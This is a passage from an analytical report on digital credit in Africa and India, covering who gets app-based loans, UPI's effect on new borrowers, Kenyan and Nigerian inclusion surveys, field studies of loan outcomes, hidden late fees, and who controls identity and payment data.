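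| Malawi | Mobile-money users near a lender's score cutoff | 47% | 35.1 | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| Myanmar | Mobile-money agents | 56% | 37.6 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| Nigeria | People who had just installed a lending app | 24% | 30.0 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| Haiti | Prepaid phone customers | 45% | 31.6 | Not given | Not given |
| Mexico | Borrowers a lender had already approved | 44% | 37.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Ghana | Farmers who had already qualified for a loan | 27% | 51.0 | 7.3 | Not given |

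The first four samples averaged 10.8 to 14.2 years of schooling, against national averages of 4.7 to 6.7. Age probably explains some of the gap, because national averages include older people who grew up when schools were scarcer, but it is unlikely to explain all of a gap of four to eight years.

The evidence on income is weaker. Robinson and colleagues conclude that most of these borrowers were much better off than average, partly because people in the Malawi sample spent about $2,460 a year, while the country's GDP per person was $625. But if that spending covers a whole household, the comparison exaggerates the difference. The Mexican borrowers look poor, with incomes of about $1,170 a year against a GDP per person of $8,348. That income is surprisingly low for customers who needed a formal job and a bank account to qualify, so the figure may be wrong.

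The Ghanaian farmers were older and had less schooling than any other group. Their lender judged them on crop production instead of phone use, so its choice of records probably affected who could borrow.

None of these samples can show how many people never applied. The Nigerian study left out everyone without a smartphone, and the Mexican one left out everyone the lender had refused. The samples also can't show what share of borrowers are women, because several research teams deliberately balanced the sexes. In Malawi, women made up 47 percent of the sample, but about 60 percent of the mobile-money network's customers were men, and men's lead in access to credit was larger still because they used mobile money more.

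A lender can treat applicants equally and still lend mostly to men. Suppose a village has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 71 percent of the men and 33 percent of the women own phones, as in rural Togo. If every phone owner applies for a loan and the lender approves half of each sex, 355 men and 165 women get loans. The lender's data would show identical approval rates, although men got more than twice as many loans.

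People also have their own reasons not to borrow. During studies in Kenya and Malawi, only about a third of newly eligible people near the cutoff took out a loan.

### Digital payments and new borrowers in India

Testing whether payment records bring in new borrowers requires comparing similar places where the records became available at different times. The rollout of India's instant payment system, UPI, happened to allow this comparison, because UPI requires a bank account and some banks joined earlier than others. People could start using UPI sooner in places where early-joining banks held most of the accounts. These places tended to keep their lead, because a payment app is more useful when the neighbours have it too.

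Alok, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access*, used this difference to study lending. Their loan records come from the credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL and cover all consumer loans in India. They compared about 12,700 postal areas, month by month, from October 2015 to January 2019. In simplified form, their equation is

loans = area + district-month + β × (after launch) × (exposure)

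"Loans" means new loans per 1,000 people in one postal area in one month. The "area" term removes permanent differences between areas, and the "district-month" term removes anything that affects a whole district at once, such as a drought. Exposure is the share of the area's accounts held at early-joining banks, from 0 to 1. UPI launched nationally in November 2016, and β is the extra lending after the launch in an area where early-joining banks held every account, compared with an area in the same district where they held none.

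The latest detailed estimates are in *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing*, slides by Puri (November 2025), one of the team. The table converts the estimates to loans per million people a month. *Fintechs* are lenders that work mainly online. *Subprime* borrowers have poor credit records, *prime* borrowers have good ones, and *new-to-credit* borrowers have none.

| Borrowers | Loans before UPI | Extra loans from fintechs | Extra loans from banks | Total increase |
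|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-to-credit | 325 | 12 | 0 | 4% |
| Subprime | 66 | 4 | 7 | 17% |
| Prime | 549 | 18 | 143 | 29% |
| All, including groups not shown | 1,104 | 48 | 181 | 21% |

Digital payments brought in new borrowers only through fintechs, and the number was small. Prime borrowers got about 70 percent of the extra loans and new-to-credit borrowers about 5 percent. Twelve extra loans a month per million people comes to about one loan for every 3,100 people over the 27 months of data after the launch.

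Puri's slides give the rise in fintech loans to new-to-credit borrowers as 27-fold in one place and 33-fold in another. These multiples make the growth look far more dramatic than absolute numbers would, because lending started from almost nothing. Before UPI, the average postal area had one fintech loan of any kind about every 14 months.

The May 2025 abstract of *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that both banks and fintechs had lent more to subprime and new-to-credit customers, though it described the banks' increase as "muted". The current version, which Puri (2025) dates to August 2025 in *New Developments in Financial Markets*, reports that only fintechs reached new-to-credit borrowers. The revised result appears robust. In the slides, the effect on bank lending to new-to-credit borrowers stays close to zero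 when the analysis compares only neighbouring postal areas or splits areas into high and low exposure. It also stays close to zero after controlling for the government's sudden cancellation of most banknotes, which happened in the same month as UPI's launch.

The extra lending did not raise defaults, according to the same slides, so fintechs were apparently finding people who could repay. They may have used payment records to do so. In the May 2025 version, Alok and colleagues report that at a fintech lending to roadside kiosk owners, owners with more UPI transactions had higher internal credit scores, larger loans and lower interest rates.

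Cramer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow Banks on the Rise*, studied 648 million Indian loans and also found that fintechs did best in lending without collateral. They used bad weather as a sign that people needed to borrow, and found that fintechs responded more strongly in unsecured than in secured lending. The researchers attribute this advantage to technology.

### Cheap internet and new bank accounts

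UPI helped new borrowers mainly where people already had cheap internet and a bank account. The telecom company Reliance Jio launched a low-cost 4G network in September 2016. The price of a gigabyte of data fell from 228 rupees in 2015 to 9 rupees in 2020, and the average distance from a postal area to a 4G tower fell from 15.1 to 2.1 kilometres between 2016 and 2020. UPI led to about 17 extra fintech loans per million people each month to new-to-credit borrowers in areas that had a Jio tower within 6 kilometres by early 2017, compared with about 4 elsewhere.

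Bank accounts made a similar difference. Where the government's programme of basic accounts had reached the most people, UPI led to about 16 extra fintech loans a month to new-to-credit borrowers per million people, compared with 4 in areas with the fewest new accounts. The basic accounts gave poorer people access to UPI, which gave them a payment record that fintechs used to lend to them. The many holders who never use their accounts do not build this record.

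The study probably understates what UPI did for India as a whole. It compares areas with more and less exposure, so it misses any effect that reached all of them equally. It also ends in January 2019, when UPI carried a small fraction of the payments it carries today. But fintechs have since competed for borrowers for almost eight years, and the next borrowers may be less creditworthy than the first.

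### Kenya's survey

Kenya's central bank surveys households every two or three years with the national statistics bureau and FSD Kenya, a development organisation. In 2024 interviewers spoke to about 20,900 people aged 16 and over, according to FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024).

Kenya has almost closed the gap between men and women in access to formal finance. According to AFI's *Financial inclusion at record high in Kenya, Central Bank survey reveals* (2024), 85.7 percent of men and 84.1 percent of women have access. The Central Bank of Kenya (2024) attributes the narrowing of the gap to mobile money.

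The people left out are mostly young or far from cities. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024) found that 9.9 percent of adults use no financial service, formal or informal, and almost half of them are rural youth. The main barriers were having no phone (64.1 percent) and no ID card (51.5 percent). Some of the people without cards were probably too young to have one, since Kenyans apply for an ID at 18 and the survey starts at 16. They can get cards soon after turning 18, unless officials delay applications from their community.

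Access also varies by county and disability. Turkana and West Pokot, in the dry north-west, are among the most excluded counties. But Mandera, on the Somali border, is among the most included, so remoteness alone does not explain the pattern. Formal access among people with disabilities is 77.9 percent, about 7 points below the national average.

Borrowing is less equal than access. Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund to lend small sums by phone to people whom banks had neglected, and 28 percent of Kenyans have borrowed from it. The Star's *Hustler Fund benefiting the rich more than poor* (2024) gives figures of 35.4 percent for urban residents and 24.2 percent for rural ones, and of 35.8 percent for the richest fifth and 18.7 percent for the poorest. The article describes the wealth figures as shares of all users, but they fit the national average better as borrowing rates. If they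 are borrowing rates, the richest fifth were almost twice as likely as the poorest fifth to use the fund.

Business Daily's *Digital loans uptake up five-fold on Central Bank oversight* reports that the share of adults who borrow from private digital lenders has also grown, rising about fivefold since 2021 to 8.8 percent. It links the growth to the central bank's clampdown on abusive lenders.

### Nigeria's survey

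Nigerians now leave far more payment records than they did three years ago, but they are no more likely to get formal credit. EFInA, a Nigerian financial inclusion organisation, interviewed 18,679 adults between April and June 2026. The table gives the results reported in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Financial Exclusion Falls to 21%* (2026).

| Adults who use (%) | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital financial services | about 47 | 64 |
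| Mobile money | 12 | 38 |
| Formal savings | 38 | 53 |
| Formal credit | 10 | 10 |

*Nigeria's Digital Finance Use Reaches 64.4% as Lending Oversight Resumes* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a slightly lower 2023 figure for digital services, 45 percent, up from 34 percent in 2020. Use rose steeply by either figure. *Opay Deepens Financial Inclusion As Digital Finance Reaches 64.4 Percent of Nigerians* (Ake, 2026) reports that the share of adults with some formal financial service rose from 64 to 73 percent.

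Mobile-money records do not necessarily lead to loans. Many of the new users may have records that are still too thin, or lenders may be unable to see them. Lending also depends on factors that records cannot change, such as interest rates. In India, banks with access to new payment data used it mainly to lend more to people who already had good credit, which suggests that Nigeria will need online lenders willing to take first-time borrowers.

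Poverty is now the strongest marker of exclusion among those the survey measured. Of the poorest fifth of Nigerian adults, 53 percent use no financial service, against 1 percent of the richest fifth, and almost half of excluded adults are in the poorest fifth. A cash economy also produces no records to lend on, and 92 percent of agricultural workers are still paid in cash. At the launch, EFInA's chair warned against designing products for an "average Nigerian consumer" (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026, *53% of poorest Nigerians remain financially excluded despite drop in national exclusion*).

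Regional averages also hide gaps. Using data from before the 2026 survey, EFInA (2025) calculated that 51 percent of adults in the North West outside Kaduna, the region's best-served state, lacked formal financial services. Lack of phone access was only part of the problem, since EFInA's *Profile of the Financially Excluded A2F 2020* (2022) found that 61 percent of excluded adults owned a mobile phone and another 24 percent used somebody else's.

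The kind of phone matters, though. According to EFInA (2025), Nigerian men are more likely than women to own a smartphone, and most women have a basic phone or use a device in another person's name. A woman with a basic phone cannot install a lending app, which fits the low share of women (24 percent) in the Nigerian app study.

### Women who borrow and women who cannot

Women who do get digital loans appear to be good customers. Singhal and ElShazly found that women scored slightly higher than men on the Zambian lender Eshandi's mobile-money model and were more likely to get repeat loans. The Cameroonian firm Yellow Factoring reported better repayment from women and charged them lower interest. At the Mexican card company Vexi, women's average credit limits rose above men's over time.

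These results may mean that lenders are too strict with women. If a lender applies the same standard to everyone, men and women who only just pass should repay equally well. If the women who only just pass repay better, the lender could approve more women at no extra risk. But the firms compare average repayment among all their women and men borrowers, which doesn't show whether women at the cutoff repay better than men there. The women who apply may also be unusually careful borrowers, because many other women never apply.

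A model that ignores sex can still disadvantage women. Suppose most past borrowers were men, and men who repaid tended to make many calls during working hours. The model will then give higher scores to people who make such calls. A woman who runs a food stall from home and makes few calls during working hours gets a low score, even if such calls don't predict whether women repay. Researchers in the Dominican Republic tested separate models for men and women. Robinson and colleagues report preliminary results in which as many as 80 percent of women would score higher on the women's model. Some countries' anti-discrimination rules could make it difficult to use a separate model for women.

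Singhal and ElShazly call the gains for women "largely incidental". Only 12 percent of the 448 scoring firms they listed mentioned women in their public materials. The share was 31 percent among firms with a woman as founder or top executive and 10 percent among the rest.

Access in Kenya also varied by type of lender. *Digital credit for all?* found that mobile banking loans were less accessible to women, casual workers and people with little schooling, while fintech loans were no less accessible to women or low-income workers. This resembles the Indian result, but the Kenyan study shows only who has loans, so it cannot separate people whom lenders refused from those who never applied.

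NCAER (2026), an economic research institute in Delhi, reports that many women in India who find work through apps, such as drivers and cleaners, struggle to get the capital they need to start because they lack income records a lender can verify.

### When lenders come to expect records

Payment records make some people newly visible to lenders. They can also leave people who still have no records worse off, even if nothing about those people has changed.

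Suppose 1,000 traders want loans, 900 of them would repay, and the lender can't tell them apart. The average risk of default is 10 percent. A lender that charges a 20 percent fee breaks even at a default rate of about 17 percent, so it lends to everyone. Then 600 of the traders start taking digital payments, and 580 of them would repay. Of the 400 who still deal in cash, only 320 would repay. The cash traders' average risk is now 20 percent, so the lender turns them all away. The 320 who would have repaid lose loans they used to get because other traders acquired records. In the thin-file formula, their group's average has fallen.

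When lenders start using digital records, cash traders may lose access to credit. This depends on traders with records being better risks on average, which is plausible but not certain, and on cash traders having been able to borrow before. Where no formal lender served them, they have less to lose, though a shopkeeper who gives credit might also treat a lack of records as a sign of risk.

No study covered here directly measures how many people lose credit in this way. The UPI study comes closest. It found no change in banks' lending to new-to-credit borrowers in places where digital payments spread fastest, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 2 percent. But that lending could have stayed the same even if banks replaced first-time borrowers who used cash with first-time borrowers who used UPI. Loan records cannot reveal such a swap because they contain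 only the people who got loans.

Other evidence is suggestive at best. Puri reports, from separate research on online shoppers' digital footprints, that people with middling credit-bureau scores can lose access when a lender adds unfavourable digital data, but those people already had records. In *Nigeria's cashless boom leaves rural women, cross-border traders behind*, Majeed (2026) reports that many in both groups have yet to adopt digital payments. Premium Times also reports that exclusion among financially dependent women rose to 52.2 percent in 2026, while formal inclusion rose among women who farm or own businesses. Dependent women may be losing access, or the better-off among them may have started businesses and left the category, so that those who remained were poorer on average.

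Kenya's national survey shows that the excluded share fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percent, but it draws a new sample each time, so it cannot show whether some people lost access while others gained it. National surveys could show this if they returned to the same households and interviewers asked cash traders whether they could still get the loans they had three years earlier from shopkeepers, savings groups and lenders.

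## What digital loans did for the people who received them

The number of loan refusals is a poor guide to the harm they do, because a refusal harms an applicant only if the loan would have helped her. The families in Jharkhand whom food shops turned away lost grain and were clearly worse off. But a market trader who is refused a loan may be unable to buy stock before a busy week, or may be spared a debt at 15 percent a month that she could not repay.

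In studies from Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria, digital loans mostly left borrowers somewhat happier or better able to get through a bad month, and seldom changed what they earned or owned. One Kenyan study found much bigger gains, but its comparison is weaker than those in the other studies.

### Comparing borrowers with people like them

Lenders pick people they expect to do well, so simply comparing borrowers with everyone else would make the loans look more helpful than they are. One way to avoid this is to compare people just above and just below the lender's cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) did this for M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that lends on the basis of mobile-money and phone records. The bank scored customers when they opened an account, kept the scores secret, and at first lent only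 to people above a fixed score. Customers within a point or two of the cutoff are much alike, so if those just above it later do better, the loans are the most likely reason. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) used the same method to study Kutchova, a loan that the phone company Airtel offers in Malawi.

The other way is for the lender to approve some people at random. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, worked with a Nigerian lender that scores applicants on their smartphone data. Of 46,937 new applicants, the lender approved about half regardless of score, unless it suspected fraud, and assessed the rest as usual. In Kenya, Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, used an experiment that a lender was already running to check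 its scoring model. The lender approved a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally have refused. Zawya identifies the lender as Tala, one of Kenya's biggest loan apps.

| Loan | Who the researchers compared | People | Typical loan and charge | Time to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | Customers just above and just below the cutoff | 4,136 | $4.80 at 7.5% for 30 days | 18 to 24 months |
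| Kutchova, Malawi | Customers just above and just below the cutoff | About 4,000 | $1.40 at 10% for 15 days | 3 to 9 months |
| Smartphone app, Nigeria | Applicants approved regardless of score and applicants who faced the usual test | 1,618 | $15 at 15–22% a month | About 3 months |
| Tala, Kenya | Low scorers approved at random and low scorers refused | 5,023 and 4,352 | $36 at 15% for 27 days | About 5 months |

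### Getting through a bad month

Kenyans just above the M-Shwari cutoff borrowed more than those just below it, and they did not borrow less from other sources. Over 18 months, about 54 percent of those above the cutoff took an M-Shwari loan, compared with 30 percent of those below, some of whom qualified later by saving in their accounts. Nearly 90 percent of households had suffered a misfortune in the previous six months, such as an illness, a theft or a lost job. Among these households, 68 percent of those below the cutoff had gone without something like meals or medicine as a result. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those above it.

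That result is shaky. The margin of error puts the effect anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues kept only the customers closest to the cutoff, the difference fell to 5.2 points and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The effect is also large for loans of about $5. Being above the cutoff led only about 24 more people in every 100 to borrow, so if borrowing explains the whole difference, it must have cut the share who went without by about 26 points among those extra borrowers. Knowing that they could borrow may have helped some people who never did. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 6 points.

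Bharadwaj and colleagues also concluded that the loans helped particularly with health emergencies. But their estimate is for a category labelled "Disease", which may well mean crop disease, because they list illness separately and found no extra benefit there. They found no effect on savings, assets or total spending. Households above the cutoff were 5.8 percentage points more likely to spend on education, but that result could easily be due to chance because they tested many kinds of spending.

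The sums were even smaller in Malawi, where access to Kutchova raised average borrowing by only about $2 over nine months. Almost nobody used the loans to cope with an emergency. Brailovskaya and colleagues asked people about past emergencies, and the typical one had cost $26.

### Feeling better without earning more

In Malawi, people who could borrow were more satisfied with their finances. Among those just below the eligibility cutoff, 55 percent said they were satisfied with their financial well-being, and the figure was 12 points higher just above it. Brailovskaya and colleagues found no effect on a broader index of financial security. A third of eligible customers borrowed, and they borrowed less than $6 each in nine months. If borrowing caused the whole 12-point difference, it must have raised satisfaction among them by about 35 points, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

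The Nigerian result is the strongest evidence that the loans made people feel better. Applicants with scores below the cutoff whom the lender approved anyway borrowed about $30 more over three months than similar applicants who faced the usual approval test. Their well-being was 0.28 standard deviations higher on an index that combines life satisfaction with a standard depression questionnaire. The typical approved applicant scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression.

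Björkegren and colleagues point out that cash-transfer programmes have improved mental health by only about 0.1 standard deviations on average, although they gave people about 11 times as much money as the loans did and required no repayment. They suggest that a small loan does more good because it arrives when the borrower asks for it. Borrowers commonly reported using loans for everyday needs, rent and medical bills. Approved applicants also borrowed less from friends and family, which may have spared them some embarrassment.

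The gain may be an overestimate for two reasons. First, borrowers still owed 46 percent of the money when the researchers called, so many had benefited from the loan but not yet felt the cost of repaying it. Second, the researchers had usable answers from only 2.8 percent of applicants in the automatic-approval group and 4.1 percent of the others. Part of that gap arose because they dropped people without a credit score, and the two groups look similar in age, schooling and sex. But if people struggling to repay ignored the survey, the results would make the loans look better than they were.

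Easier approval did not measurably change income, spending, savings or people's ability to handle a crisis. The lender also set the size of the first loan at random, between about $3 and $36, and this made no significant difference to well-being. The researchers can rule out large effects on most of these outcomes, but not moderate ones. The estimates for people with scores below the cutoff are about half as precise as those for everyone else, so probably only a few hundred of the people surveyed were in that group.

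### The income gains at Tala

Chen and colleagues found that Tala's loans improved almost every outcome they measured. Because the researchers could not visit borrowers, they looked for signs of prosperity in phone data that applicants let Tala's app collect. The table shows the change among randomly approved applicants relative to those Tala refused.

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Average sum in text messages about payments | 14.9% |
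| Average M-Pesa balance | 8.2% |
| Cities visited in a month | 9.4% |
| Phone masts passed in a month | 63.6% |
| Text messages on the phone | 26.8% |
| Monthly income, as the applicant reported it | 20.8% |
| Likelihood of having work, as the applicant reported it | 23.5% |

A 21 percent rise in income within five months would be remarkable for loans averaging $36, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers built their sample. Tala approved people at random, but it recorded most of these measures only when somebody applied for a loan. The main comparison therefore covers only people who applied again. Borrowers can do that only after they have repaid, so anyone who took the first loan and defaulted is missing from the approved group. The refused group consists of people who came back after a rejection, perhaps because they were still short of money.

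Suppose Tala approves 100 low scorers, and 80 repay and do a little better while 20 default and do much worse. The comparison would include some of the 80 but none of the 20, so the loans would look good even if they had no effect on average. Chen and colleagues matched each approved borrower with a refused applicant who had a similar score and applied at about the same times. Matching makes the groups more alike at the start, but it does not correct for the missing defaulters.

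The researchers tried to address this problem with a second test, using data that Tala's app collects every month whether or not a person applies again. Among 10,155 approved borrowers followed for an average of 235 days, they still found gains of 24.1 percent in the average payment, 4.4 percent in M-Pesa balances and 4.6 percent in cities visited. This only partly solves the problem, because people can delete the app, and someone who owes Tala money and is tired of reminders has a good reason to. The app's monthly data also don't include income or employment, so the evidence on those comes only from the weaker comparison.

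Applicants reported their own income on a loan form, where a higher figure might help them get a loan, and someone applying for a fifth loan knows more about what works than someone Tala has always refused. The phone measures have a similar weakness. M-Pesa texts its users to confirm each payment. The average loan was nearly three times the average payment in these texts, so repaying several loans could raise the average without the borrower being any richer. The researchers removed Tala's own messages and everything from the 24 hours after an application, but this would not remove M-Pesa's confirmations of later repayments.

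Even without these problems, phone data are a rough guide to how well somebody lives, as the tests in Nairobi and Togo showed. Someone who passes more phone masts could have a growing business or be spending longer looking for work.

Some of the results for particular groups are more believable. Gains in income and employment were larger for people with no credit-bureau score and for those who said the loan was for a business. Borrowers who got more credit also did better, but Tala offers bigger loans to people who have repaid, and those who are doing well find it easier to repay. Their better results are therefore not good evidence against overborrowing, as Chen and colleagues took them to be.

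### Testing the cutoff

Lenders seldom have repayment data on the people they refuse, and the M-Shwari and Kutchova studies cannot fill this gap because they cover only people close to the score cutoff. In Malawi, only about 44,000 of the 590,000 customers Airtel's scoring firm assessed for Kutchova had high enough scores to borrow, so that study provides little evidence about most of the other 546,000. Approving loans at random lets researchers follow people well below the cutoff.

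At Tala, 23,946 people whom the model would normally have refused repaid a first loan and applied for another. The study leaves out the others whom the model would have refused, so without knowing how many of them defaulted, we cannot tell whether the cutoff was in the wrong place.

At a 15 percent charge, a single Tala loan breaks even at a default rate of about 13 percent, using the same calculation as for the trader's $50 loan. But the approved borrowers in the study took an average of 4.5 loans in five months. If everyone who repaid the first loan took and repaid 4.5 loans of the same size in total, each would pay charges equal to 67.5 percent of one loan, and Tala would break even if 40 percent of first-time borrowers defaulted. That figure is an upper limit, because the calculation ignores Tala's costs and assumes that every good borrower returns. Even so, a lender that judges applicants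 only on the first loan could refuse many people who would be profitable over several.

In the Nigerian sample, about 7 percent of loans ended in default and 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once. Because these figures cover the whole sample, they do not show whether low scorers defaulted more often than the score predicted. On M-Shwari, about 7 percent of first loans went bad both above and below the cutoff. This does not test the score either, because customers below the cutoff had to build up savings before they could borrow, which would have weeded out some of the riskier ones.

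Random approval gives clearer evidence about welfare. In Nigeria, people whom the lender would normally have refused gained 0.28 standard deviations in well-being when they were approved, so its cutoff was excluding people whom loans would have helped, at least for three months. Applicants above the cutoff showed no gain because the lender approved them in both the treatment and control groups. Unemployed people and those with the lowest scores seemed to benefit most, though Björkegren and colleagues call this evidence speculative, and the differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, the lender was turning away the people its loans would have helped most.

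Lenders do not design credit scores to find the people whom a loan would help. Airtel's scoring firm ranked customers by the profit it expected from them. According to Brailovskaya and colleagues, the most profitable customers were those who repaid late and paid extra fees.

### Late fees and fast money

Kutchova's late fees were high and hard to find out about. The published terms gave a fee of 2.5 percent for every 15 days, but Airtel charged 12.5 percent after the first 15 days and another 10 percent after 30. A borrower who repaid a month after taking the loan therefore owed fees of 32.5 percent instead of 10. First-time borrowers learned the real figure from a text message less than a day before the loan was due. The researchers discovered it only when they analysed Airtel's loan data.

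Borrowers repaid 38 percent of loans in full and on time, 47 percent in full but late, 4 percent in part, and 11 percent not at all. On average Airtel got back 105 percent of what it lent, because the fees from late payers more than covered the defaults. On a $1.40 loan, the first late fee is about 18 cents. About a fifth of late loans belonged to people who had enough in their mobile-money accounts but did not send it. Airtel took the money from their accounts just after the deadline and added the fee. The people who paid these fees tended to be young and relatively well educated, so the poorest were not the main victims.

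Explaining the terms did not help people avoid default. Brailovskaya and colleagues randomly divided 26,467 eligible customers into groups and offered one group a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the cost of borrowing. People in that group knew more about the loans afterwards, but 42.5 percent of them borrowed in the next nine months, compared with 40.6 percent of a group that got no lesson. They were also slightly more likely to default at least once (21.3 percent compared with 19.7), because they took out more loans. About 65 percent of those who finished the lesson said it had made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought. The lesson used the published late fee, so it understated the real cost, but most customers had not known there was a late fee.

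Making borrowers wait longer for their money seems to reduce defaults. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied a Mexican online lender whose loans were about $75 to $150, due in 7 to 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Research Links Quick Access to Digital Loans to Higher Default Rates*. They also used a regression discontinuity to compare borrowers who got their money at different speeds. Doubling the delivery time from ten hours to twenty cut the likelihood of default by 21 percent. If 20 in every 100 borrowers would have defaulted with the faster delivery, about 16 would with the slower one. Prina suggests in VoxDev's *Is faster always better?* (2021) that a delay may give people time to plan how to use and repay the loan.

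In Mexico, similar people defaulted less often when the lender changed the product, although lenders normally treat the risk of default as a fact about the applicant. Some applicants whom lenders refuse as too risky might therefore be acceptable customers for a slower loan. A surge of borrowing in Malawi suggests the same thing. On the day Airtel advertised Kutchova, customers took out over 2,000 loans, twice as many as in a normal week, and on average Airtel recovered less than it had lent them.

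A delay also hurts people who need the loan for medicine, and a lower default rate does not show how many borrowers went without. A lender could offer the slower loan to people it would otherwise refuse and keep fast loans available to everyone who already qualifies.

### Satisfied borrowers and distressed ones

Valentine Amondi, a trader in Homa Bay, Kenya, took a digital loan of 10,000 shillings ($77). The lender deducted 4,000 shillings in advance, so she received 6,000 and owed 10,000 a month later, a charge of 67 percent on the money she received. Within days, the lender's agents began calling to demand repayment. "I wouldn't take the loan again even if it's my last option," she said in an article on Zawya.

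Experiences like Amondi's are compatible with the research, partly because the researchers studied different lenders. Her lender charged more than four times Tala's usual rate and about nine times M-Shwari's, and her loan was 16 times the size of the average M-Shwari loan. The lenders in the studies were mostly large firms willing to share their records with economists. Tala says it does not contact the friends and family of borrowers who default. Omri Even-Tov, who worked on the Tala study, has warned that its findings may not apply to the whole market because some lenders are predatory.

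An average gain can also hide losses among a single lender's borrowers. If 85 percent of the approved Nigerians had gained 0.4 standard deviations in well-being and the other 15 percent had lost 0.4, the average gain would still have been 0.28. The study was too small to identify a minority like this. In Nigeria, 94 percent of borrowers said they did not regret borrowing, but an appendix table lists 68 percent as "Better off without" the lender. The main text does not discuss that figure, and the label may not match the question people answered.

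The studies also measure the effect of access to one lender, mostly for new borrowers. A third of the Nigerians surveyed had also borrowed from other digital lenders, and a person in serious trouble may owe money to several. Loans get bigger as customers repay, so people who have borrowed for years have the most to lose, but the longest of these studies lasted only two years.

Some people refused by large lenders might go to a lender like Amondi's, and the refusal would then harm them beyond the loss of the loan. The Nigerian results are mildly reassuring. Low scorers who faced the usual test borrowed more from friends and family, and slightly more from moneylenders, than low scorers whom the lender approved automatically, but they borrowed no more from other digital lenders.

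## What banks, telecoms and governments gain from holding the records

If one lender refuses a trader, she can apply to another, but both will ask the same few organisations about her. Nigeria has one NIN register, and in Kenya one company runs the mobile-money ledger that most people use. Lenders have to accept these organisations' prices, terms and outages, and some of the organisations lend money themselves.

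### The price of an identity check in Nigeria

Nigeria's ID commission, NIMC, charges a private company ₦50 million (about $31,500) for a direct software connection to the NIN register, plus an annual licence fee of ₦3 million, according to Arise TV's *NIMC Increases Rates for Services by 20%, Cites Market Realities, Inflation*. Non-governmental agencies pay ₦10 million plus ₦2 million a year, and government agencies pay nothing.

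If the ₦50 million is a one-off charge, the connection costs a lender about $33,400 in its first year. That is about 3 cents per customer for a lender with a million customers, but $33 for a lender with a thousand. A lender that earns $5 on a $50 loan cannot pay $33 to check the borrower, so small lenders will buy checks from a reseller such as QoreID or Youverify, which presumably adds a margin. The fee favours large lenders over small ones, although NIMC itself does not lend.

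NIMC can reasonably defend raising most of its fees by at least 20 percent, because it had not changed them during a decade of inflation and many of its services probably still cost less in real terms than they did ten years ago. But a lender that thinks the price is too high cannot buy a NIN check from another register. NIMC can also earn money twice when a check fails, because the lender pays to run it and the customer may have to pay to correct her record.

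An online lender can sometimes use a BVN check instead of a NIN check, but it then depends on the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which runs the BVN database and is partly owned by the commercial banks that compete with the lender. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that NIBSS has favoured its owners.

In its February 2026 fintech report, the Central Bank of Nigeria proposes cheaper and more reliable access to both databases, according to a summary by the law firm Templars, *CBN Fintech Report* (2026). The central bank wants minimum service levels (promises about how often a system works and how fast it replies), backup arrangements and better commercial terms for the firms it regulates. Templars mentions no target price or uptime.

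The central bank can push NIBSS, which it partly owns, but NIMC is a separate agency. The plan's first step on digital ID access was a review with other agencies, due within three months. If NIMC must fund itself, it has good reason to resist a price cut, so the government may have to replace the lost income before checks get much cheaper.

### Banks and the delay of open banking

Banks can profit from customers' records by not sharing them. If a bank keeps a customer's statements to itself, other lenders know less about her, and the bank faces less competition when it offers her a loan.

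Nigeria's central bank published a framework for open banking (consented data sharing) in 2021 and detailed guidelines in 2023. Yet the 2026 report still listed an implementation roadmap among its tasks for the first three months, with guidance on data portability and consumer protection due within nine months. India's Account Aggregator network had already gone live in 2021.

The delay may be one reason formal credit in Nigeria has not grown along with mobile money, though thin credit files and high interest rates could also explain it.

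At a 2025 workshop in Kenya on sharing financial data, representatives of banks and telecoms argued that they had spent heavily to acquire their data and would not share it, even under a framework that emphasised customers' privacy. About 50 people attended the workshop, the first of its kind since 2018. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on it as part of nine months of fieldwork among credit-scoring firms in Nairobi.

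Their argument has some force, since companies will invest less in good records if competitors can use them for free. It is weaker for payment records, which a bank or telecom creates anyway when it moves money for a customer. Charging a fee that covers the cost of sending the data, and requiring lenders who read other companies' records to contribute their own, would meet most of the objection. Nigeria's central bank proposes a similar requirement for credit reporting.

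### Safaricom's loans and its rivals' workarounds

Safaricom lends on its own records through M-Shwari. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, the scorecard drew on customers' call records and airtime purchases, which no other lender had. Loans ranged from 100 to 50,000 shillings, or about $1 to $500. Mwesigwa and colleagues read the World Bank's Findex survey as showing that a quarter of Kenyan adults now borrow only from mobile-money providers.

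Mwesigwa and colleagues estimate that Safaricom holds more than 95 percent of Kenya's telecom and fintech data. When a facilitator at the workshop asked what open data would need to succeed in Kenya, several participants named Safaricom and called it a national chokepoint for payments data. Safaricom's representative replied that the company had made competition possible in fintech and banking. This is partly true, because most digital lenders would have no way to pay out or collect a $50 loan without Safaricom's M-Pesa.

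Lenders that cannot see the M-Pesa ledger can use the payment texts M-Pesa sends to customers' phones. Tala's lending app, for example, collects these texts with the customer's permission. Many of the people Mwesigwa and colleagues met considered this the best way to score someone with no credit-bureau record. The chief executive of one start-up said that in countries like Kenya the "highest form of financial records" is in text messages.

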